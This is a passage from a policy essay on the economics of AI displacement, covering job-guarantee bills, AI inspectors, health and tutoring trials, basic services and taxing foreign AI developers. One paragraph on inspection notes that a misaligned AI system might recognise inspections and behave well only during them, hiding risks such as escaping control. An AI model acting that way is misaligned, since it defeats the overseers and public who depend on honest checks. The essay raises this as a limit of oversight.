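People may not need many hours of work, either. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found in British survey data that moving from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less cut the risk of poor mental health by about 30%, and longer hours brought no further benefit. At $20 an hour, a job of eight hours a week would pay $8,320 a year. If overheads shrank in proportion, it would cost $12,064, almost the same as one person's basic income. Giving half the workforce such a job would cost about $1 trillion a year.

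### The bills in Congress

Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, would use the proceeds of its token tax to fund a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, whose initials deliberately recall the New Deal's WPA. The agency would award competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits, and the Office of Rep. Greg Casar also lists unions as eligible. According to PRIA, the grants would cover 17 areas, including child care, housing, conservation and local news. Jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance comparable to that of federal employees, and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A "natural person" would have to perform the main duties, so grants could not fund jobs done mainly by AI. Up to 20% of the money could go to training.

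This is a jobs programme but not a guarantee, because nobody has a right to a job and the number of jobs depends on how much the tax raises. A 3% tax on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $3 billion. After the full share for training is taken out, that would pay for about 50,000 jobs at $48,256 each.

*Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) has a much larger goal, to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. It would adjust the tax rate until that happens. If a company replaces a worker with AI services that cost $50,000 a year, a 3% tax on those services raises $1,500, so it takes 32 lost jobs to pay for one new one. If the services cost $10,000, it takes 161. Replacing every lost job would require a tax of 97% in the first case and more than 480% in the second. As AI gets cheaper, the tax pays for fewer new jobs per lost job, although cheap AI would displace the most people.

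Funding for the jobs would also shrink if the programme succeeded. The bill's tax rate rises when unemployment passes 5%, and people in grant-funded jobs count as employed, so creating those jobs would lower both unemployment and the tax rate.

A smaller bill, the *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026*, would test a real guarantee by funding up to 15 areas for three years and promising a job to every adult resident who applied. The bill comes from Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey, and Senator Cory Booker, also of New Jersey, has a Senate version. The jobs would have union coverage where similar workers already have it, and the areas could not use them to replace existing staff. The Labor Department would then measure the effect on private wages, poverty, health and children's schooling.

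Only areas with unemployment at least 50% above the national rate could apply, so the pilot would test the guarantee as a remedy for unemployment in a few poor places. If AI pushed national unemployment to 30%, an area would need a rate of at least 45% to qualify.

The pilot bills will also expire with the old Congress, but jobs have more political support than that suggests. In April 2026 the Working Families Party, a small left-wing party that mostly backs Democrats, proposed union jobs rather than a cash dividend as its answer to AI, and more than two dozen Democratic candidates and representatives supported the plan, according to Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026).

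### Organised workers with one employer

People in guaranteed jobs would meet every week, so they would be easier to organise than people who receive a payment at home. Under the Levy plan, they would also pay payroll tax and so build up rights to Social Security. Someone who earned $33,280 a year for 35 years would retire on about $1,600 a month under the 2026 formula, and could say they had paid for it. A programme with 85 million members would be hard to abolish, since only about 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election.

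Workers in a job guarantee would have much less power through strikes than through votes. A strike by a park crew would leave the grass uncut. If all 85 million workers stopped, the government would save $54 billion a week in wages while AI kept the shops stocked. Care workers could do real harm by striking, but mostly to the people they looked after.

The state would employ the workers, fund their wages and write labour law. The pilot bill lets managers suspend or release workers who are "generally disruptive". Workers have a right to a review, but an official could easily apply those words to a union organiser. A government can also withhold funding. In 2022 India's central government stopped funding the rural scheme in West Bengal, which an opposition party governed, and gave corruption as the reason. Millions of people who had done nothing wrong lost work they had a legal right to, and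 courts did not order it to restart until 2025.

Argentina's unemployed had no work to withhold, so they applied pressure by blocking main roads. Their organisations won a say in who got places on Plan Jefes, which brought them more members but also made them dependent on the ministry that allocated the places. An unconditional basic income alongside the job guarantee would reduce that dependence.

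### Jobs inspecting AI

Checking AI systems might give workers in a job guarantee more leverage than tending parks, because the public lacks reliable information about these systems. Large numbers of people could do some of this work, such as comparing an AI system's benefit decisions with the files, calling patients to ask whether an AI system's advice was right, or visiting data centres to see whether the chips there match the register.

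Having more inspectors helps find rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that occurs once in N cases, inspectors need to check about 3 × N cases. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 cases, that is 300,000 checks. If each takes ten minutes, 30 people working 32 hours a week could do them in a year. For a fault that occurs once in 10 million cases, it would take 3,000 people a year.

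The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a fault and that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is checking. Neither assumption holds for the most dangerous failures. A misaligned system that recognised inspections could behave well during them, and few people could spot a subtle flaw in AI-written code. Even METR's specialists doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. The public would therefore learn a lot from mass inspection about everyday errors and bias, but much less about whether a system might escape control.

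A guarantee also has to take everyone who applies, whereas an inspectorate has to select and train its staff. Guaranteed jobs could cover the routine checks, and the best workers could move up to a permanent inspectorate. Even at $150,000 each, 100,000 inspectors would cost $15 billion a year, or 0.3% of federal receipts, so the government could pay them from general taxes rather than a levy that falls when AI sales fall. Their pay would then stay the same even if their findings delayed a release.

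Inspectors would need the right to publish what they found. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every working nuclear plant, rotates them at least every seven years so they don't grow too close to the operator, and puts most of their reports online. An AI inspectorate without those rules would mainly inform the government, which could keep bad findings quiet.

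## Health care, education and AI access provided in kind

Many of the jobs a job guarantee would create, such as caring for older people or helping in schools, are in services that governments already pay for. If AI could do much of that work, a government could directly provide more care and schooling for the same money, whether or not it also paid a basic income.

Services are already a large part of the welfare state. Public social spending averaged 20.5% of GDP in OECD countries in 2022, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. Roughly three fifths of such spending is cash, mainly pensions, and two fifths is services, mainly health care. This total excludes schools and universities, which cost governments around another 4% of GDP. With education included, services and cash each come to about 12% of GDP.

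### Why services keep getting more expensive

Suppose a factory worker makes ten shirts an hour, a nurse sees two patients an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. Labour then costs $2 per shirt and $10 per patient. If new machines let the factory worker make twenty shirts an hour, the factory can pay $40 an hour. The hospital has to pay its nurses about the same, or they will leave. Labour still costs $2 per shirt, but it now costs about $20 per patient, even though the nurses are as efficient as before.

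The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. He pointed out that a country can afford the higher cost because it makes more of everything else. But a government that funds the nurses has to collect a growing share of GDP to provide the same care.

The OECD expects public health spending, now about 15% of government budgets, to rise by 1.5% of GDP by 2045, according to DevelopmentAid's *OECD: healthcare quality improves but cost pressures climb*. Ageing, new treatments and higher expectations account for much of this increase, so ending the cost disease alone would not stop it.

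AI could let each nurse look after more patients, and falling wages elsewhere would ease the pressure to raise nurses' pay. But if hardware such as robots were scarce, hospitals could face similar pressure to pay more for it. If a robot could earn its owner $50 an hour building other robots, a hospital would have to pay $50 an hour to use it.

### What a health service could save

The table shows a health service with a budget of $100 billion a year. The split is a round-number assumption, and so is the price of AI, set at a fifth of the cost of the staff it replaces.

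| $ billion a year | Today | AI does half the staff's work | AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| AI and robots | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Drugs and supplies | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Buildings and equipment | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| *Total* | *100* | *76* | *52* |

Halving the labour cost saves 24% of the budget, and even a health service with no staff costs more than half as much as before. If spending on drugs and buildings grew by 3% a year after inflation, the increase would cancel out the $24 billion saving within 16 years.

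The treasury would keep less than $24 billion because, at a 17% tax rate, it would lose about $5 billion of tax on the $30 billion of lost wages, and many of the former staff would need support. Patients might also use more care if it were easier to get. An AI doctor that anyone could consult at any hour would find illnesses that people now ignore, and treating them would require drugs and operating theatres.

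Public health spending in the United States is over 8% of GDP, according to the OECD. A 24% saving would be worth about 2% of GDP, or a fifth of the test bill.

### Evidence on diagnosis

Whether AI could do half the work is a separate question, which researchers have tested most thoroughly on diagnosis. Microsoft announced results for its MAI-DxO system in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI system decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only the information requested.

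EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The comparison somewhat favors the AI because the physicians worked alone, while a real hospital would refer many of the hard cases to specialists. The test also measured diagnoses, not whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but has given no start date.

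Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess hospital have tested AI on real emergency records. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study* reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o1 model, using only the written records, outperformed practising physicians. That model dates from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. But people had examined the patients and written the notes. Diagnosis is also a small part of a hospital's wage bill, and a system that reads records cannot wash a patient or set a broken leg.

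### Evidence on tutoring

Trials of AI tutors in 2026 gave conflicting results. Researchers report the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class past about 10 of every 100 classmates.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports a trial of Google's own Gemini tutor, in which teachers planned lessons around the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers struggling pupils in Tennessee who practised maths on the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor available beside each exercise. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave randomly chosen instructors at the University of Maryland an AI study assistant for their course pages. In *Instructor-designed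 AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design AI tools for their own classes.

| Trial | Students | Length | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 in 12 schools | Eight weeks | +0.26 in maths |
| Tennessee | Struggling pupils in 18 schools | Two years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in maths |
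| University of Maryland | 2,379 | One semester | −0.37 in grades, among sections of the same course |
| 19 universities | 7,200 | Three semesters | +0.26 to +0.32 in exams without AI |

How students used the AI probably explains much of the difference. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students met the target for time spent on the tutor, and those who started with stronger maths gained most. In Tennessee, the typical pupil sent the tutor no messages on two thirds of the days they practised, and gains were about the same as with the website alone. At Maryland, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% involved practice or test preparation. Students there also participated less in online coursework, which may have lowered their grades directly. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

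AI can teach well when students keep using it. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave students an hour of preparation for the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate study. Overall, AI tutoring raised scores as much as expert human tutoring, though the study could not establish this for the verbal section alone. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session, while the researchers put the cost of a human tutor at $75 an hour.

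None of the trials tested a school without teachers. The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring, but few public schools ever hired such tutors, so replacing them would save little. AI therefore looks more likely to improve schooling at about its current cost than to halve the wage bill.

### Basic services, or the cash to buy them

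Supporters of universal basic services want governments to provide more necessities free. In 2017 a group at University College London proposed adding housing, food, local transport, and phone and internet access to the free health care and schooling Britain already had. The group estimated the cost at about £42 billion a year, or 2.3% of GDP, and limited it by offering free housing and meals only to some households. Dividing the same money equally among all residents would give each about £640 a year in cash, too little to pay for housing.

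Equal cash payments work badly for health care because people need different amounts of care. In the United States, the 5% of people with the highest costs account for about half of all health spending in a year, and insurers have a strong incentive to avoid covering them.

A free service also keeps its value when prices rise, provided the government keeps funding it. Inflation eroded the value of Iran's cash payments, but a patient entitled to a free operation would still get the same operation after prices rose, though underfunding can make patients wait for it.

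Recipients sometimes value a service at less than it costs. The economists Amy Finkelstein, Nathaniel Hendren and Erzo Luttmer estimated that Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, was worth between $0.50 and $1.20 to recipients for each dollar the government spent. The value can be below a dollar partly because hospitals had already been treating many uninsured people for little or nothing. Cash is better where people's tastes differ more than their needs. For example, a free bus pass is worth far more to a London commuter than to someone in a village without buses.

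### AI as a right

Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model and could use it, sell it or give it away. He did not say who would pay for it. A government could collect the computing power by taxing chips and having their owners pay the tax in computing time.

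The slices would be small today. If the government divided the previously assumed $100 billion of annual AI sales among all American adults, each would get $370 worth a year, about 3% of the test bill's payment. A fixed number of tokens would also lose value as AI got cheaper, so the slice would have to be a percentage of total capacity.

Most people would probably sell their slices to businesses if they were allowed to. The scheme would then resemble universal basic capital, and it would pay well if hardware became the scarce input. If sales weren't allowed, the scheme would give people a capable assistant but no money for expenses such as rent.

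A public institution could also build a model itself. In September 2025, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus, along with its training data and methods, so anyone can inspect, adapt or run it. Copying the model costs almost nothing, though running it takes chips. A hospital can run Apertus on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company, and no company can withdraw the model.

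Apertus was weaker than the best commercial models even when it came out, but some services do not need the best model. The 7-cent tutor in the trial by Northcutt and colleagues, for example, used Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model from Google.

A public AI model limits what commercial suppliers can charge, even if it is weaker than theirs. Suppose a commercial system would save a hospital $30 million a year before its fee, and a public one would save $20 million a year after running costs. The hospital should then pay no more than $10 million a year for the commercial system. Without the public model, the supplier could ask for nearly $30 million a year.

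### The state as a customer

Government purchases could give the public more influence over AI developers than most fines do. In the middle column of the hospital table, AI costs $6 for every $100 that the health service used to spend. On the same assumptions, AI for American public health care would cost about $150 billion a year, 50% more than the $100 billion assumed for total AI sales today. A developer would worry more about losing a share of that spending than about New York's $1 million fine for a first violation.

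In 1966 the United States government refused Medicare money to hospitals that segregated patients by race, and more than 1,000 hospitals integrated within a few months. Today it could put similar conditions on health spending, requiring any AI supplier to accept outside safety audits, report errors and give notice before changing a model. The terms would have to cover the whole company, because a developer could supply a safe hospital assistant while running a more dangerous model in its own laboratory.

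Patients and parents would also notice many failures without seeing a developer's internal reports, but somebody has to believe them. From 1999, managers of British post office branches complained that Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, showed money missing that they had not taken. The Post Office trusted the software, and courts convicted more than 900 people, many on evidence from Horizon. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024. The Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon in 2025 because it had not managed to replace it.

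Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is a milder example of growing dependence. In March 2020 the American software company Palantir agreed to organise the NHS's pandemic data for £1. Its next contract was worth £23.5 million over two years. In November 2023 NHS England awarded a group led by Palantir up to £330 million over seven years for a platform that connects hospitals' data on beds, waiting lists and operations. Other companies could bid, but Palantir had spent three years learning how the NHS's data worked. The contract allows Palantir to use patient data only on the NHS's instructions, but NHS England first published it with most pages blacked out, which made its other terms hard for patients to check.

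A government that could not run its hospitals without one AI supplier would struggle to enforce safety terms. If an audit found the supplier's model unsafe, the health minister would have to choose between using it anyway and closing wards. Keeping several suppliers would help. The Microsoft research suggests this is feasible, because the method behind MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of models from various companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

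Hospitals would also need people who could take over if every supplier failed. Keeping a tenth of the original staff in reserve would cost the health service in the table $6 billion a year, reducing its saving from $24 billion to $18 billion. Managers could test the reserve by running one hospital without its usual AI system for a day, much as they already test emergency generators.

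## Countries that host no large AI developer

A hospital outside the United States that replaces nurses with an American company's AI sends abroad part of what it used to pay in local wages. If AI did most paid work, most countries would send money abroad in this way. *Position* notes that the leading developers are American or Chinese, and that the next tier, such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, is also in rich countries.

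### Where the money goes

In the model by Growiec and colleagues, the income a country's residents have after tax is

Inc = (1−τ_K)(1−ζ_K) × rK + (1−τ_H) × wH + (1−τ_AI)(1−ζ_AI) × p_AI·AI + T

rK, wH and p_AI·AI are what capital, human work and AI earn in the country, and the τ terms are the tax rates on each. T is what the government pays to people. The two ζ terms are the fractions of capital and AI that foreigners own.

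If foreigners own all the AI, ζ_AI is 1 and the AI term is zero, however much AI the country uses. The country can keep some of the money only through T, if its government taxes it before it leaves. Inequality among residents may fall, because the biggest winners live elsewhere, but the country is poorer. The result is the same if an autonomous AI keeps the proceeds instead of foreign shareholders. A country that imports its AI would therefore be a little like humanity in Korinek and Lockwood's later stage, living on what it can tax from an owner it does not control.

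A hypothetical middle-income country has 50 million people and a GDP of $500 billion. It imports AI services worth 5% of GDP, or $25 billion a year. These services do work for which employers used to pay $50 billion a year in wages. In this example, the displaced workers find no other jobs, prices stay the same, and the government taxes wages at 20% and profits at 15%.

| Change, $ billion a year | Developer at home | Developer abroad |
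|---|---|---|
| Wages | −50 | −50 |
| Employers' profits | +25 | +25 |
| Income of the AI company and its suppliers | +25 | 0 |
| *National income* | *0* | *−25* |
| Tax on wages | −10 | −10 |
| Tax on profits | +7.5 | +3.75 |
| *Tax revenue* | *−2.5* | *−6.25* |

The importing country loses tax revenue equal to 1.25% of GDP, two and a half times what it would lose if the developer were based there. If wages were initially half of GDP, this is the loss when AI has replaced only a fifth of them. If AI replaced four fifths, the loss would be 5% of GDP. The example leaves out growth, which could make up some of the loss if cheap AI let local companies expand.

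### Taxing AI where people use it

Value added tax (VAT) is the easiest tax to apply. More than 100 countries already charge it on digital services from abroad, according to VATupdate (2025), which summarises a Tax Foundation article recommending VAT as the less confrontational option. But a business subtracts the VAT on its purchases from the VAT it owes on its sales, so the tax raises nothing from the AI that businesses buy, which is the AI that replaced workers in the example.

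Revenue from the token tax in *Position* would also go to the customer's country, but the tax has the same gap because it exempts business use. The table assumes that consumers buy a fifth of the $25 billion and that nobody uses less AI because of the tax.

| Measure | Revenue, $ billion a year | Share of the $6.25 billion gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15% VAT on consumers' AI | 0.75 | 12% |
| 10% token tax on consumers' AI | 0.5 | 8% |
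| 3% tax on all AI sales | 0.75 | 12% |
| 10% token tax on all use | 2.5 | 40% |
| 25% token tax on all use | 6.25 | 100% |

The VAT figure is generous, since consumers would otherwise have spent much of that money on other taxed goods.

It also matters who bears the tax. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* describes a case in which foreigners would. Suppose Facebook earns $3 billion from British advertisers at its most profitable price, and showing one more advert costs it nothing. A 2% tax on revenue takes $60 million but doesn't change that price, so the shareholders pay. AI fits this case less well because every answer uses chips and electricity. If a developer spends 60 cents to earn each dollar, a 10% tax on revenue affects its pricing like a rise in costs to 67 cents. It would probably pass some of that on to local customers. EconoFact finds little conclusive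 evidence about who bears even the existing digital services taxes.

### Digital services taxes and the American response

Digital services taxes are the closest existing precedent for taxing AI developers based abroad. They take a percentage of what large digital companies earn from a country's users, even if the companies have no office there, which corporate income tax generally requires. France's 3% tax applies only to groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and French revenue of at least €25 million, so few French companies pay it.

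Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria together collected about $3.6 billion from digital services taxes in 2025, according to *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) by CCIA, an American technology lobby that relies mostly on official figures. That is more than twice what they collected in 2021, but only about $14 per resident. The taxes cover advertising, marketplaces, social media and search, so they would miss most sales of AI unless governments widened them.

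Even small digital services taxes provoked the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026) reports that Canada promised to drop its 3% tax in June 2025, after President Trump cut off trade talks, and repealed it in March 2026. India halted its tax on digital advertising, and Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries agreed not to tax American social media platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *It’s Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026). In August 2025 Trump also threatened to restrict chip exports to countries that kept such taxes, which could hurt a country trying to build its own AI more than a tariff would.

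In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). If the country in the example sold $25 billion of goods to the United States and the tariff halved that, its exporters would lose $12.5 billion in sales, 17 times what a 3% tax on AI would raise.

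Trump's tariff threat may be harder to carry out than it sounds. In February the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs he imposed under an emergency powers law, and the replacement tariffs could last only 150 days. European governments have mostly not given in. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brussels would not back down. Poland sent a digital tax bill out for consultation in August, according to *31 mld zł od BigTecha?* (2026) on the technology site Spider's Web.

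On 21 November António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed an EU-wide levy to help fund the EU budget. It would take 3% of the digital revenue of companies with revenue above €750 million worldwide and at least €50 million in the EU. EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) reports that negotiators hope to discuss the legislation in 2027. The US government rejected the proposal. Any new EU tax needs the consent of every member state, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant, according to Kitson's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (2026).

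*Position* concedes that the United States and China could block token taxes in the same way, and suggests that willing countries act together. The EU passed its AI Act despite American opposition. But the EU, the largest such group, must agree on taxes unanimously, so one government that hosts the companies' European offices could block a token tax.

A digital tax can be useful even to a country that expects to repeal it. Experts quoted by Moroses (2026), in *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals*, thought that governments could offer to repeal theirs in return for lower tariffs.

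### Tax talks at the OECD and the UN

Many countries adopted digital taxes as a stopgap until the OECD finished a global deal. In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed to set a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals and to let countries tax part of the profits the biggest companies earn from customers there. Under the second part, customers' countries would share a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue. If AI developers had a 40% profit margin, the example country could tax about $1.9 billion of profit. A 15% tax on that profit would raise $0.28 billion a year, less than half of what a 3% tax on sales would raise. If the developers made no profit, the country would get nothing.

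Even that is unlikely. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, did not expect this part of the deal to move forward without American support.

Many poorer countries have turned to the United Nations, where each state has a vote. Nigeria and the other African states led the push for a UN tax convention, which negotiators are discussing in Nairobi until 10 December 2026. They have three more sessions before the text is due at the General Assembly in September 2027 (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). One of its two protocols would cover taxes on cross-border services, including digital ones. Lower-income countries already lose an estimated $47 billion a year to tax abuse, about half of what they spend on public health.

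Only eight countries voted against the terms for negotiating the convention, but they included the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. The United States has said it will reject the outcome. The convention could still matter without the United States if Ireland joined, because American companies bill many foreign customers through Irish subsidiaries. Ireland's opposition to the EU levy suggests it might not join.

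### Buying a share

A country can also buy shares in the AI companies that receive the money its workers once earned as wages. To cover the $6.25 billion gap with a 4% annual payout, the example country would need about $156 billion of shares, or 31% of GDP. If its pension system had assets worth 20% of GDP and put a tenth of them into AI companies, it would hold $10 billion of shares and receive $0.4 billion a year. That is worth doing as insurance, but it does not replace a tax system. Many middle-income countries also limit how much their pension funds can invest abroad, partly because governments want the funds to buy government bonds.

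Foreign shareholders depend on the host country's laws too. Senator Sanders's 50% levy would take half of a Kenyan or Chilean pension fund's stake in an American AI company and give it to a fund for Americans. In a serious conflict, a country can lose access to its foreign assets altogether, as Russia did in 2022 when Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves.

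Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal by M. B. Garman that would give a country shares without its having to buy them. Companies would hand shares to a public fund in proportion to their sales in the country. If a $2 trillion developer made 1% of its sales there and the contribution rate was 5%, the country would receive 0.05% of the company, or $1 billion. The developer could leave the market if it thought staying was worth less than that.

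### Promises to share a windfall

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary route in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would commit themselves, before anyone knew which of them would succeed, to give away part of any extreme profits for the benefit of humanity. Signing early is cheap because each company thinks such profits unlikely. The authors measure "extreme" against the output of the whole world, and in their illustrative schedule the share rises in steps:

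| Slice of annual profit, % of world output | Share given away | The same slice in dollars, if world output is $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

A company that earned $2 trillion a year, far more than any company earns now, would give away about $171 billion. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, that is $21 each, and the example country would receive about $1 billion, a sixth of its gap. A company that earned $12 trillion would give away $2.2 trillion, or about $260 per person. The $3.2 trillion of the American test bill, divided the same way, would come to about a dollar a day per person.

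No large AI developer is known to have adopted such a clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it abolished the cap in a restructuring and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions and then allowed the restructuring. People in other countries, who were among the supposed beneficiaries, had no formal say.

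Suppose a company with a windfall clause earned $2 trillion and refused to pay the $171 billion it had promised. If the clause were only an announced policy, probably nobody could sue. An American court might well enforce a contract with an independent trust, but the company could book its profits in an affiliate that never signed, or negotiate a smaller sum with the trustees. Congress could also ban or heavily tax the payments, and would be under pressure to do so if Americans had lost their own wages. A foreign court could order the company to pay, but a developer that sells over the internet may own almost nothing in that country to seize.

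The promise would be stronger if companies gave the trust something now, such as warrants, which are rights to new shares if the company's value passes a set level. The trust would then own property instead of relying on a future board to keep the promise. It would still need protection from the host country's legislature, and no private contract can provide that.

### What these countries can refuse

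People outside the United States and China cannot vote for the governments that regulate the leading developers. Most of their own governments have influence mainly through control of access to their markets. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Italy demanded little money, and OpenAI could make the changes everywhere at once. A larger demand, like a tax, risks American trade retaliation. In July 2026 Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices over fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

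A few countries control something that AI developers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could in principle demand safety conditions from every developer in the world, but ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a say over where they go, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. Mineral producers have less leverage. Chile mines about a quarter of the world's copper, but data centre builders can buy copper elsewhere.

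Hosting a data centre gives a government more influence than subscribing to an AI service does, because the government can tax the data centre, inspect it or cut off its power. But the chips usually have foreign owners, so most of the income leaves the country. The United States also decides who can buy the best chips, and the owners can build their next data centre in another country.

People in these countries have good reason to be careful about AI. In the household model used earlier, an American on average consumption could accept a 4.2% risk of death for an extra $12,000 a year. With the same log utility, someone who consumes $6,000 a year and would receive only the $21 windfall payment should accept a risk of about 1 in 1,200. The calculation leaves out the wages people might lose and what they gain from using AI, which could be a lot where doctors and teachers are scarce.

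The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was one of two initiatives in November 2026 that tried to give these countries a voice on safety. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The alerts would be valuable to governments that now learn about failures from the news. But the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

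On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Unlike in Paris, every country would be included, but the UN cannot make the United States or China accept inspectors.

The deadline falls about two months after the UN tax convention is due, so governments will be negotiating over AI's profits and its risks at the same time, and could link the two. Canada gave up its digital tax to restart trade talks. A group of countries with a large enough market could offer to drop their digital taxes in return for full safety reports and prompt notice of incidents. These would cost the developers little money and might be easier for the US government to accept than a tax.
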